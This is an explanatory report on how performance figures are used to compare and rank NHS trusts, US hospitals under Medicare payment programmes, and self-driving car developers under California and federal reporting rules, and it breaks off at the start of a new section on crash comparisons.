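The government's main argument is that people have a right to the information. Wes Streeting, the health secretary who introduced the tables, said that patients and taxpayers "have to know" how their local services compare with the rest of the country, and that the tables would show where help was urgently needed. In the background notes to its announcement, the government conceded much of the statistical case against the tables, saying that differences between neighbouring trusts are unlikely to be significant and that a rank is only a rough guide to where a trust sits among its peers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to publish ranks that most readers will take more literally than the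 government advises.

NHS England used to put a quarter of trusts in each segment, so one trust could move up only if another moved down. It has dealt with this fault by setting fixed thresholds for 2026/27, based on the average and spread of the previous year's scores. An average score below 1.94 puts a trust in segment 1, the top segment, and one above 2.77 puts it in segment 4. In principle every trust could now reach segment 1, though scores on many measures still depend on how other trusts do.

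The change made trusts' results harder to compare over time. NHS England published the results for the first quarter of 2026/27 on 10 September 2026 (*NHS oversight framework*, 2026). For the first time, trusts had figures for the same season in two successive years. NHS England had been waiting for these because hospitals do worse in winter and many trusts catch up with their targets just before the financial year ends. But Patient Safety Learning reports that the new framework also raised the number of measures for acute trusts from 23 to 35, so an acute trust's segments for the two years come from different measures and different cut-offs. Averages of more measures also tend to lie closer together, so fewer trusts may reach the top or bottom segment under thresholds that NHS England derived from the shorter list. A trust can better judge whether it has improved by comparing its results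 on individual measures whose definitions have not changed.

Outside analysts have begun to test how far the ranks depend on such choices. In *Rating the rankings* (2026), the consultancy CEPA offers a dashboard that reorders the acute trusts after adjusting for structural differences or requiring all of them to "sit the 'same exam'". The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) examined the latest acute results that November and found five problems. According to a summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, it concluded that NHS England should construct the tables more simply and consistently if they are to give a meaningful picture of performance.

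## Medicare payments for hospital achievement and improvement

American hospitals can lose money when their results compare badly. Under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, Medicare withholds 2% of its basic payments to hospitals and redistributes the money based on their results on deaths, complications, infections, patients' opinions and cost. In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, Medicare will share about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the rules by an association of healthcare finance managers.

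The programme compares a hospital with other hospitals and with its own past performance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives each hospital up to two scores on each measure, one for achievement and one for improvement. CMS's *The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program* explains that only the higher score counts.

### Two scores for each measure

Both scores depend on results from an earlier baseline period. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital VBP Program* (2024), a guide by a CMS contractor, defines the achievement threshold for most measures as the median result of all hospitals in that period, and the benchmark as the average result of the best tenth. The improvement threshold is the hospital's own result in the baseline period. Because the achievement threshold comes from past results, every hospital could in principle pass it.

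The contractor gives the formulas in Quality Reporting Center's *Part 2* (2023):

achievement points = 9 × (result − achievement threshold) ÷ (benchmark − achievement threshold) + 0.5

improvement points = 10 × (result − improvement threshold) ÷ (benchmark − improvement threshold) − 0.5

CMS rounds each score to the nearest whole number. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives only the ranges: 1 to 9 points for achievement, 0 to 9 for improvement and 10 for reaching the benchmark. The formulas fit these ranges. A result at the achievement threshold gives 0.5, which rounds to 1, and a result just short of the benchmark gives slightly less than 9.5 on either scale, which rounds to 9. To earn one improvement point, a hospital must close at least a tenth of the gap between its old result and the benchmark. The formulas also work for infections, where lower is better, because the numerator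 and denominator both change sign.

### Equal results, unequal points

Suppose higher results are better on a measure with an achievement threshold of 0.50 and a benchmark of 0.90. Two hospitals each have a current result of 0.62, but one started at 0.30 and the other at 0.58.

| | Started at 0.30 | Started at 0.58 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement | 9 × 0.12/0.40 + 0.5 = 3.2, so 3 points | 9 × 0.12/0.40 + 0.5 = 3.2, so 3 points |
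| Improvement | 10 × 0.32/0.60 − 0.5 = 4.8, so 5 points | 10 × 0.04/0.32 − 0.5 = 0.75, so 1 point |
| Score that counts | 5 | 3 |

CMS combines all the measures into a total score out of 100 to set each hospital's payment. It multiplies the 2% it withheld by that score, as a fraction of 100, and by a factor, the same for every hospital, that makes the payments add up to the sum available. Quality Reporting Center uses a factor of 3 for illustration. If the two hospitals had total scores of 50 and 30, the first would get back 3% of its basic payments and the second 1.8%. After subtracting the 2% withheld, the first would gain $200 on a $20,000 payment and the second would lose $40. Two extra points on one of the six safety measures, which together make up a quarter of the total score, would add only about $10 to the same payment.

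A hospital that improves can earn more points than one with better results. If the first hospital reached 0.67, it would earn 6 points for improvement, while a hospital that had stayed at 0.70 would earn 5 for achievement. A patient choosing between them should therefore compare their results rather than their points.

The argument for improvement points is that achievement points alone give low-performing hospitals little reason to improve. A hospital that went from 0.30 to 0.49 would still be below the achievement threshold and earn no achievement points, but it would earn 3 improvement points.

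Only hospitals that started below the achievement threshold can benefit from the improvement score. The threshold is usually the median, so these are usually the worse half of hospitals. For a hospital that started exactly at the threshold, both formulas use the same fraction, x, the share of the gap to the benchmark that the hospital has closed. Achievement gives 9x + 0.5 and improvement gives 10x − 0.5, so achievement is higher until the hospital reaches the benchmark, where x is 1 and the two are equal. A hospital that started above the threshold, with the same final score, has closed a smaller share of its own gap and earns even fewer improvement points.

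### Under-reporting and luck

Where hospitals count their own events, the improvement score can also be unaffected by undercounting, provided a hospital counts the same share of events in both periods. For infections from urinary catheters, the result is the number of infections counted divided by the number that a national model predicts. In fiscal year 2024 the threshold was 0.650 and the benchmark was zero, which makes the improvement formula 10 × (1 − result ÷ baseline result) − 0.5. The share counted affects both results equally, so it cancels exactly.

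Suppose two hospitals both halve their true ratio from 1.6 to 0.8. One detects 90% of its infections and reports 0.72, while the other detects 50% and reports 0.40. The careful hospital earns no achievement points and the careless one earns 4, although their patients are equally safe. Both earn 5 points for improvement, so the scores that count are the same. If their true ratios had been 0.8 all along, they would have scored 0 and 4. The improvement score therefore corrects for the difference in detection only when hospitals improve enough for it to count.

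It also rewards regression to the mean. CMS calculates an infection ratio for any hospital with at least one predicted infection, and counts that small vary widely by chance. For example, a hospital might have two predicted infections a year and a constant true rate that also averages two. If it had one infection in the baseline year, it would average about 2.2 points in the performance year, assuming infections occur independently. If it had four in the baseline year through bad luck, it would average about 5.0 points for the same care.

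Hospitals would find it hard to exploit this by doing badly on purpose, because a baseline year for one payment is usually a performance year for an earlier one. Infections in 2024 helped determine payments in fiscal year 2026 and are also the baseline for fiscal year 2028, so a hospital that let infections rise in 2024 would have lost money in 2026 before it could gain any from improvement in 2028.

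### Where the money went and whether care improved

Marc Elliott of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues studied how the scoring of patients' ratings of their care affected payments to 3,152 hospitals in 2015. These ratings then made up 30% of the total score. AJMC's *Payment Tied to Patient Experience Improvement Benefits Hospitals Serving Minority Patients* reports that achievement accounted for 96% of the differences between hospitals' scores for these ratings. Improvement points had a small effect overall, as expected if only the worse half of hospitals can gain from them.

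A hospital can also earn up to 20 consistency points for its patient ratings, based on its weakest result among the survey's topics. It gets all 20 if it reaches the median on every topic, and none if its result on any topic is as bad as the worst hospital's in the baseline period. Elliott's group found that consistency points substantially raised the scores of below-average hospitals. Payments for improvement and consistency did more for low-performing hospitals with a disproportionate share of minority patients. Because the programme only redistributes money, other hospitals paid for these gains.

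The researchers concluded that the payment structure was working as intended because it limited how much money moved away from hospitals that served minority patients and gave weak hospitals a reason to improve. Their figures support the first claim better than the second, since a formula can send money to weak hospitals without changing how they treat patients. CMS has since removed a separate health equity adjustment from the scoring, beginning with fiscal year 2026, according to MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. Hospitals with many poor patients therefore depend more on the improvement and consistency points.

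Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, found no evidence that the incentives had meaningfully raised patients' ratings. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supported the research, overall ratings across 3,452 hospitals rose by 6.1 percentage points between 2008 and 2014, but most of the rise came between 2008 and 2010, before the programme began. Someone who compared only 2008 and 2014 might have credited the programme with the whole rise. Hospitals with low initial ratings improved more than the others, which is what improvement points are meant to achieve, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

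Figueroa also led an observational study of patient deaths, published in the BMJ in 2016. PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for a single public insurer, stated its conclusion from the study in the headline *Medicare’s Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program has not improved mortality outcomes*. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent. They also cover the programme's early years, when less money was at stake. The programme affected 1.5% of basic payments in its third year, compared with 2% now. Neither study tested improvement points on their own. A scheme that gave them more weight might do better, but nobody has shown that it would.

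### A penalty by rank alone

Each year, Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. It gives no credit for improvement. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* lists the measures, which are five kinds of infection and a composite called PSI 90 that covers ten other kinds of harm, such as pressure ulcers, falls and blood clots after surgery.

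CMS first limits extreme results so that one very bad figure cannot dominate a hospital's score. It then converts each result to the number of standard deviations above or below the national average, where above means worse, and averages the six numbers. In CMS's worked example, a hospital is worse than average on two measures and better on four. Its total score is −0.0782, below the cut-off for the worst quarter, so it keeps its full payment.

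This rule would treat the two hospitals at 0.62 in the earlier example alike, because only current results count. But it always penalises about a quarter of hospitals. For fiscal year 2027, CMS expects to penalise 721 of 2,891, and about 721 would still lose money if every hospital halved its rate of every kind of harm. A hospital just inside the worst quarter loses 1% of all its Medicare fee-for-service payments, while one just outside loses nothing. The ranks of hospitals near that cutoff are uncertain, as they are for English trusts, yet they determine which hospitals are penalised.

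A hospital that counts fewer of its infections benefits in both the penalty programme and the Value-Based Purchasing Program, because both use the same five infection measures. These measures make up five-sixths of the total score in the penalty programme, and hospitals report the infections themselves. One measure covers central-line infections, which the four centres in Lin and colleagues' study counted very differently. Hospitals have 30 days to check CMS's calculations, but they can't correct their reported infection counts during that period. This rule prevents late changes to the counts but doesn't reveal infections that nobody counted.

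### Hospitals that look harder find more blood clots

Surveillance bias arises when some organisations look harder for a problem than others, find more of it and therefore seem more dangerous. The best-known hospital example concerns venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a vein and may travel to the lungs. Some clots cause no obvious symptoms, so doctors find them only if they order a scan.

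*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether recorded clot rates were a valid measure of hospital quality. It combined public data on 2,838 hospitals with Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 or 2010. If the measure were valid, hospitals that more reliably gave patients preventive treatment should have had fewer recorded clots. They had slightly more, though the association explained only about 4% of the variation.

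The researchers also scored hospitals on signs of quality such as size, accreditations and participation in quality initiatives. In the top quarter by this score, 95.5% of patients received the recommended preventive treatment, compared with 93.3% in the bottom quarter. Yet the top quarter had 6.4 recorded clots per 1,000 patients after adjustment for risk, compared with 4.8 in the bottom quarter. A ranking by clot rate would therefore have tended to put hospitals with higher quality scores below the others.

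Differences in how often hospitals scan for clots may explain the differences in their clot rates. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most did 167. The adjusted clot rate rose with each quarter, from 5.0 per 1,000 patients in the lowest to 13.5 in the highest. If patients were equally safe in all four groups, the hospitals that scanned least were finding at most 37% of their clots.

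The causation could also run the other way. Hospitals whose patients have more clots see more swollen legs and breathlessness, so they order more scans. But if symptoms explained all the extra scanning, scans would find clots at about the same rate at every hospital. The figures imply about 16 clots per 100 scans at the hospitals that scanned least and 8 at those that scanned most. This comparison is rough, because the clot rates are adjusted for risk and a patient may have several scans. It suggests that the hospitals that scanned most also examined many patients with weaker signs of a clot, and found some clots that other hospitals would have missed. The study's data cannot separate the two effects precisely, but a measure this sensitive to scanning is a poor basis for ranking hospitals.

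A hospital's own clot rate may still be a useful guide if its scanning habits stay the same. Similarly, The Hospitalist's *Imperfect metrics are a potential problem* accepts such measures as a way for hospitals to find internal problems, but sees real limitations in using them to determine payments and rankings. Paying hospitals for improvement could make their own trends unreliable too, because a hospital that went from scanning as often as the top group to scanning as rarely as the bottom group might report 63% fewer clots without preventing any.

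### The critics and CMS's response

Clots after surgery are component 12 of the PSI 90 composite. According to MDedge's *VTE rate not accurate measure hospital quality*, the investigators said that this component in effect measures how much hospitals use scans. Edwin Livingston, then a deputy editor of JAMA, which published the study, suggested that many patients might also be receiving preventive treatment that was unlikely to help them, because the standards relied on older guidelines that overestimated its benefits. On this view, even high rates of preventive treatment at well-equipped hospitals are doubtful evidence of good care.

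A later study in The Hospitalist examined individual patients' records and found that 16% of doses of drugs to prevent clots were missed because patients refused them or staff withheld them for a procedure. If one of these patients develops a clot, it counts against the hospital even though the hospital may not be at fault. The study also questioned whether the measure identifies preventable clots accurately enough for use in payment.

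CMS has kept the clot measure in the composite, and in July 2026 it left the penalty programme unchanged for fiscal year 2027. The clot measure is one of ten components in one of the programme's six measures, so it will rarely decide a penalty except for hospitals near the cut-off. CMS has also developed a new measure of clots after surgery that uses electronic health records, with advice from a panel of doctors and patient advocates described in its *Summary of Technical Expert Panel Evaluation of Measures* (2024). The new measure starts in fiscal year 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). It belongs to a scheme that cuts payments to hospitals that don't submit data, whatever their results. Two measures of preventive treatment for clots will leave that scheme at the same time.

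Electronic records contain clinical details that insurance claims lack, which should make it easier to tell which clots a hospital could have prevented. They still omit any clot that nobody scanned for. Publishing each hospital's scanning rate beside its clot rate would at least let readers compare hospitals that scan at similar rates.

### Keeping scores comparable when measures change

In the Value-Based Purchasing Program, where a false trend would cost or earn a hospital money, CMS is more careful about changes in how it measures performance. For example, it has revised the patient survey, so for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 it will score hospitals, and compare them with their own past, only on the six of eight topics that have not changed. HFMA explains that CMS will multiply the points for those six topics by 8/6 to keep the maximum score the same.

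From fiscal year 2032, the programme's five measures of deaths will include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and cover two years instead of three. CMS will apply the new definition to both the baseline and performance periods, so hospitals' improvement scores will compare the same types of patients. The shorter period won't necessarily make the results less precise. If half of a hospital's Medicare patients are in Medicare Advantage, including them doubles the number of patients each year, and two years of data will cover a third more patients than three years did.

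Health Capital's *CMS Releases 2026 IPPS Final Rule* reports that infection ratios in the penalty programme are moving to a new baseline year, 2022. The new baseline changes how many infections the national model predicts, so a hospital's ratio can rise or fall even if its infections don't change. This may distort trends more than rankings. If the new model raised every hospital's predicted infections by 10%, every ratio would fall by about 9% and every hospital would seem to have improved, but their order would stay the same.

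## California's reports on self-driving cars

Developers need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or run self-driving cars on the state's public roads. From 2014 until April 2026, those testing cars also had to report their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves self-driving mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires a person to take control. In many test cars, that person is a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat ready to take over. The developer with the most test miles per disengagement does not necessarily have the safest cars.

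### What moves miles per disengagement

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the old legal definition of a disengagement. It covered detected failures of the technology and takeovers "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires" them. The second part depends on the safety driver's judgment and the developer's instructions to its drivers.

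Suppose two developers' cars make mistakes at the same rate, with 10 per 100,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. One developer tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, so they also take over 40 times unnecessarily. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over unnecessarily only 10 times. The first developer has 50 disengagements, or one every 2,000 miles, and the second has 20, or one every 5,000. The second looks two and a half times as good, although its testing may be more dangerous because its drivers leave themselves less time to react.

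The choice of roads can matter even more. If a car averages one disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and one every 1,000 miles downtown, a developer that does 90% of its testing on quiet roads will report about 5,300 miles per disengagement. A developer that tests the same car 90% downtown will report about 1,100.

The California DMV warned against ranking developers in its last annual release on the subject, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

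In the reports for 2019, Baidu, a Chinese internet company, reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or about one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or about one every 13,000, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported 68 in 831,040 miles, or about one every 12,000. Baidu had the best rate, though the other two had driven far more, but its lead over Waymo could be due to chance. At Waymo's rate, Baidu's cars would have averaged about 8 disengagements over the same distance, and would have had 6 or fewer nearly three times in ten.

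Baidu's trend was no more reliable as a measure of safety. For 2018 it reported 88 disengagements in 18,093 miles, or one every 206 miles. Its cars are unlikely to have become 88 times safer in a year, so a change in its routes, takeover policy or way of counting probably explains much of the difference.

A developer with more disengagements and steady habits could learn something by comparing its own reports from year to year. With counts as large as Waymo's, a change of more than about a quarter between one year and the next would be hard to attribute to chance. But moving into commercial service tends to make a developer's years hard to compare, because disengagement reports left out commercial driving, along with driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. If a developer gets permission to run a commercial service on quiet roads and stops testing there, its miles per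 disengagement will fall even though the car is the same, because only the harder roads are left in its reports. Commercial driving is now a large part of the total. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, while all developers together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

### Why the DMV abolished the reports

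New regulations ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that safety drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons, not because the system has failed. It no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely a system performs. This objection counts against using disengagements to track one developer's safety over time as well as to compare developers.

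The same document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". That is broader than the legal definition, which mentions only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the regulator's description didn't match the legal definition, developers probably also differed from one another on what to count.

An earlier draft of the regulations would have expanded disengagement reporting, and the industry collectively opposed it. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters asked for reports of system failures instead, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. The statistical case for this change is good, even though it came from the organisations whose safety was in question. However, the public has lost a record of when worried safety drivers took over cars with no evident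 malfunction.

### What developers report instead

The new reports depend on the type of permit. The schedule below comes from the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
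| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within days, and monthly | Within days, and monthly | Within days, and monthly |

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer must report each time a safety driver takes over because of a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes routine takeovers, so it should reduce the differences caused by how cautious each developer's takeover policy is. Developers must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they cannot omit one because a simulation suggests that no harm would have resulted.

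Developers still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car with working sensors misreads a row of traffic cones and the safety driver intervenes, one developer may call that a failure and another may call it a precaution. The report form lists construction, weather and other road users among the possible causes, which suggests that the DMV wants developers to report more than broken parts. A driver who takes over early may also prevent a failure from becoming apparent. The new count is more comparable between developers than the count of disengagements was, but how much more is unknown.

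An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Developers must report how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Other people can see these stops, so they are harder to leave out of a report. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had previously learned of them only from social media and news reports.

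The main gap concerns remote assistants, employees who advise a car from a distance without driving it. A stop does not count, however long it lasts, if the car moves off by itself or after such advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Assembly's paper notes that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not have counted. The count can also include stops that are not the developer's fault. In 2023, for example, activists disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

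Hard braking has the most exact definition. Developers must report any braking by the self-driving system that meets all of these conditions:

- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour;
- it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds;
- the road has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

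Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 metres per second, which is not enough to qualify. The car must brake at that rate for about 0.6 seconds, or at 6 metres per second squared for half a second. The DMV changed an earlier threshold because it would have included too many harmless manoeuvres and misled the public.

The count of hard braking is the most comparable of the new measures of driving behaviour because it does not depend on a safety driver's opinion. But it is ambiguous, since a car may brake hard to avoid a child or because its software has misidentified a shadow as a child. Developers report the reason for braking, although they rely on their own software to identify it. They could also lower the count by limiting most braking to 4.9 metres per second squared, which might make some crashes worse.

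Even the exact threshold does not produce a fair rate, because the braking rule covers only faster roads, while the mileage rule requires totals for each car and permit that don't separate fast roads from slow ones. Suppose two developers each have one hard braking event per 10,000 miles on faster roads, but one does 80% of its driving there and the other 20%. Dividing reported events by total miles will make the first seem to brake hard four times as often.

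Mileage requires the least judgment to report. It measures exposure, which the federal crash reports lack, and developers now have to report it for commercial service as well as testing.

California collects the full federal report on each crash in the state, whatever permit the developer holds. All developers use the same form and reporting threshold, although their ability to detect minor contacts may differ. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, the DMV requires developers to keep reporting to California under the June 2025 version so that the data series continues.

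Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car seems to break a traffic law. These notices don't rely on developers to detect their own violations, but a developer whose cars drive where there are more police will probably receive more of them.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026. No developer has a full year of the new figures, and none can combine them with its earlier disengagement figures, because those measured something else.

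### What a permit requires

The DMV grants permits in stages, not by ranking developers. A developer tests with a safety driver, then without a driver, and then applies for commercial deployment. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

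California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives more detail on the last step. The test miles must cover the conditions in which the developer intends to operate. A maker of heavy trucks may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 test miles at a given stage outside California. Applicants for driverless deployment must also submit a year of data on crashes, hard braking and immobilisations. The requirements set no maximum for any of these, so a rate alone does not determine whether an applicant passes.

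Meeting the mileage minimum is weak evidence of safety. A car that averages three events per 50,000 miles has a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Driving 50,000 miles without an event therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one event per 17,000 miles. Human drivers injure people far less often than that. Even 500,000 miles without an event would rule out only rates above about one per 167,000 miles.

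The DMV therefore relies mainly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". It must cover topics such as hardware and software faults, cybersecurity, remote operations and incident handling. The DMV judges each developer against a fixed standard, but the standard is not numerical. The developer writes the argument and submits a description of its evidence, not all of the evidence. The DMV may consult outside experts. It dropped a proposal to make developers report every material change to the safety case within 10 business days, after developers objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome.

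Once it had issued a permit, the DMV could only suspend or revoke it, or seek a voluntary agreement with the developer. It can now also cut the developer's fleet, exclude certain roads, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. It can act at once against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Under the testing rules, a developer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied.

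### Pony.ai and Cruise

The Assembly's paper counts only two developers against which the DMV had acted by June 2026. In both cases the grounds were particular events.

In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV soon withdrew the developer's permit. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic program had apparently mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position. The self-driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the federal regulator considered the fix sufficient for the three affected cars. The DMV later let the developer resume testing, but with a safety driver.

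With a safety driver present, the same shutdown might have been counted as one disengagement among dozens, and the count would not have shown that this one left almost no time to react. Investigators found both the danger and the fix by examining the single crash.

Cruise had one of the better disengagement figures in 2019. In August 2023, soon after another state agency let Cruise expand its commercial service in San Francisco, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could not yet impose a partial restriction, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

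On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permission to operate without a driver after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained that permission, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

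The dragging was a serious failure, and the alleged concealment also cast doubt on the developer's other reports. Developers supply nearly all the figures that the DMV receives. If a developer hides part of an event that the DMV already knows about, the DMV has little reason to trust the developer's count of events that nobody else saw. An improving trend in that developer's figures would not restore trust, because the figures would also improve if the developer reported a smaller share of its events.

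### The bar on Waymo's freeway driving

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. On 5 November, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard" from repeated entries into zones where people were working.

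Waymo's earlier fix did not prevent the latest incidents. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that they followed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had paused freeway rides that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed the rides in late July after updating its software. The DMV was in effect comparing Waymo's current and past performance on a single fault. Waymo's cars may have entered fewer closures per mile after the update, but that would not have settled the matter, because workers were still in danger.

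Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and that no collision had occurred in the construction zones. By its own calculation, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. That figure and the DMV's finding can both be correct. If closures made up one mile in 10,000 and the cars were 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere, the added danger would raise their overall crash rate by only about 1%. The restriction suits a risk concentrated in one setting, since it lets Waymo continue on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

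Acting on events also has a weakness, because regulators are more likely to learn of some developers' faults than others'. Video of the encounter with the highway patrol had spread widely online before the DMV announced the bar, and a developer with few cars could have a worse fault that nobody films. Waymo also drives far more than its competitors and so has more opportunities to be caught. For these reasons, the bar is not good evidence that Waymo is more dangerous than other developers, but regulators should still address a known hazard.

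To return to the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). These conditions set no numerical threshold. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, without entering any, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand. It can collect these encounters while testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, as it still does. But whenever a specialist takes over near a row of cones, Waymo and the DMV will have to decide whether the car would have stopped by itself.

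## United States crash reports and comparisons with human drivers

Federal crash reports cover the whole United States, but unlike California's reports on self-driving cars, they don't include mileage. NHTSA, the vehicle safety agency, has collected them since 2021 under its Standing General Order. They help the agency find possible defects, but they don't reliably show which company's cars are safest. Researchers have still used them to compare the developer Waymo with human drivers.

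### What companies have to report

The order applies to 106 companies and covers both self-driving cars, which do all the driving within set conditions, and cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steer and control their own speed but require the driver to watch the road throughout. A company must report certain crashes if either system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

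| Type of crash | Self-driving cars | Level 2 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Within five days | Not required |
| Other property damage | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Not required |

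NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. One report can be enough to prompt an investigation, so the agency wants reports quickly, before anyone has verified them. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. On its website, NHTSA adds that first reports may be incomplete and that companies can ask to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. Even an accurate record of crashes, which can justify an investigation, may not be enough to rank developers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often mistake data like these for a comparative evaluation.

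### Crashes that a company doesn't hear about

A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified them. But some companies have much better ways of finding out about crashes than others.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Consumer Reports (2026) describes the Board's findings in its comments on the order. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not set up the data link to transmit information about crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the investigators contacted it.

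Two crashes are too few to estimate Ford's capture rate. But fatal crashes attract the most attention, and if Ford heard of one only by chance, it has probably missed some in which an airbag inflated and no one was seriously hurt.

Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify and report any crash they have the technical means to detect. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already covers information from any source and that the agency checks police reports, media reports and complaints for missing crashes. Those checks work best for publicised crashes and are less likely to find a crash that the police recorded without mentioning driver assistance.

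The problem is smaller for self-driving cars, which usually have many sensors and good data links. Their developers' reports differ more in how serious the crashes are.

### The break in June 2025

Before 16 June 2025, developers of self-driving cars had to report almost any contact that caused damage, however slight. The rules since then mainly exempt crashes in which another vehicle hits the self-driving car and does less than $1,000 of damage. The change affects some developers more than others.

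Suppose two developers each filed 100 crash reports a month under the old rules. Minor knocks from other vehicles, which no longer have to be reported, accounted for 80 of the first developer's reports and 40 of the second's. If nothing changes on the road, the first will now file 20 reports a month and the second 60. Both will seem to have become much safer, and the second will seem three times as dangerous as the first.

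The number of reports also fell because the new rules generally require only one company to report a crash. Previously, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise filed separate reports on the same crash, as did Waymo and its test-driver contractor, Transdev.

Researchers can make data from before and after the rule change more comparable by counting only crashes that were reportable under both versions, such as those in which an airbag inflated. Injury counts are slightly less comparable because, as NHTSA describes the new rules, a developer may not have to report a minor injury if nobody went to hospital, another vehicle hit the self-driving car and the damage was slight. Waymo (2025) had to combine two federal files, one for each version of the rules, to continue its own series.

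NHTSA considers trends when deciding whether to change the order. It rejected a proposal to shorten the 30-second window partly because a significant change might make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

### Equal numbers of reports, unequal crashes

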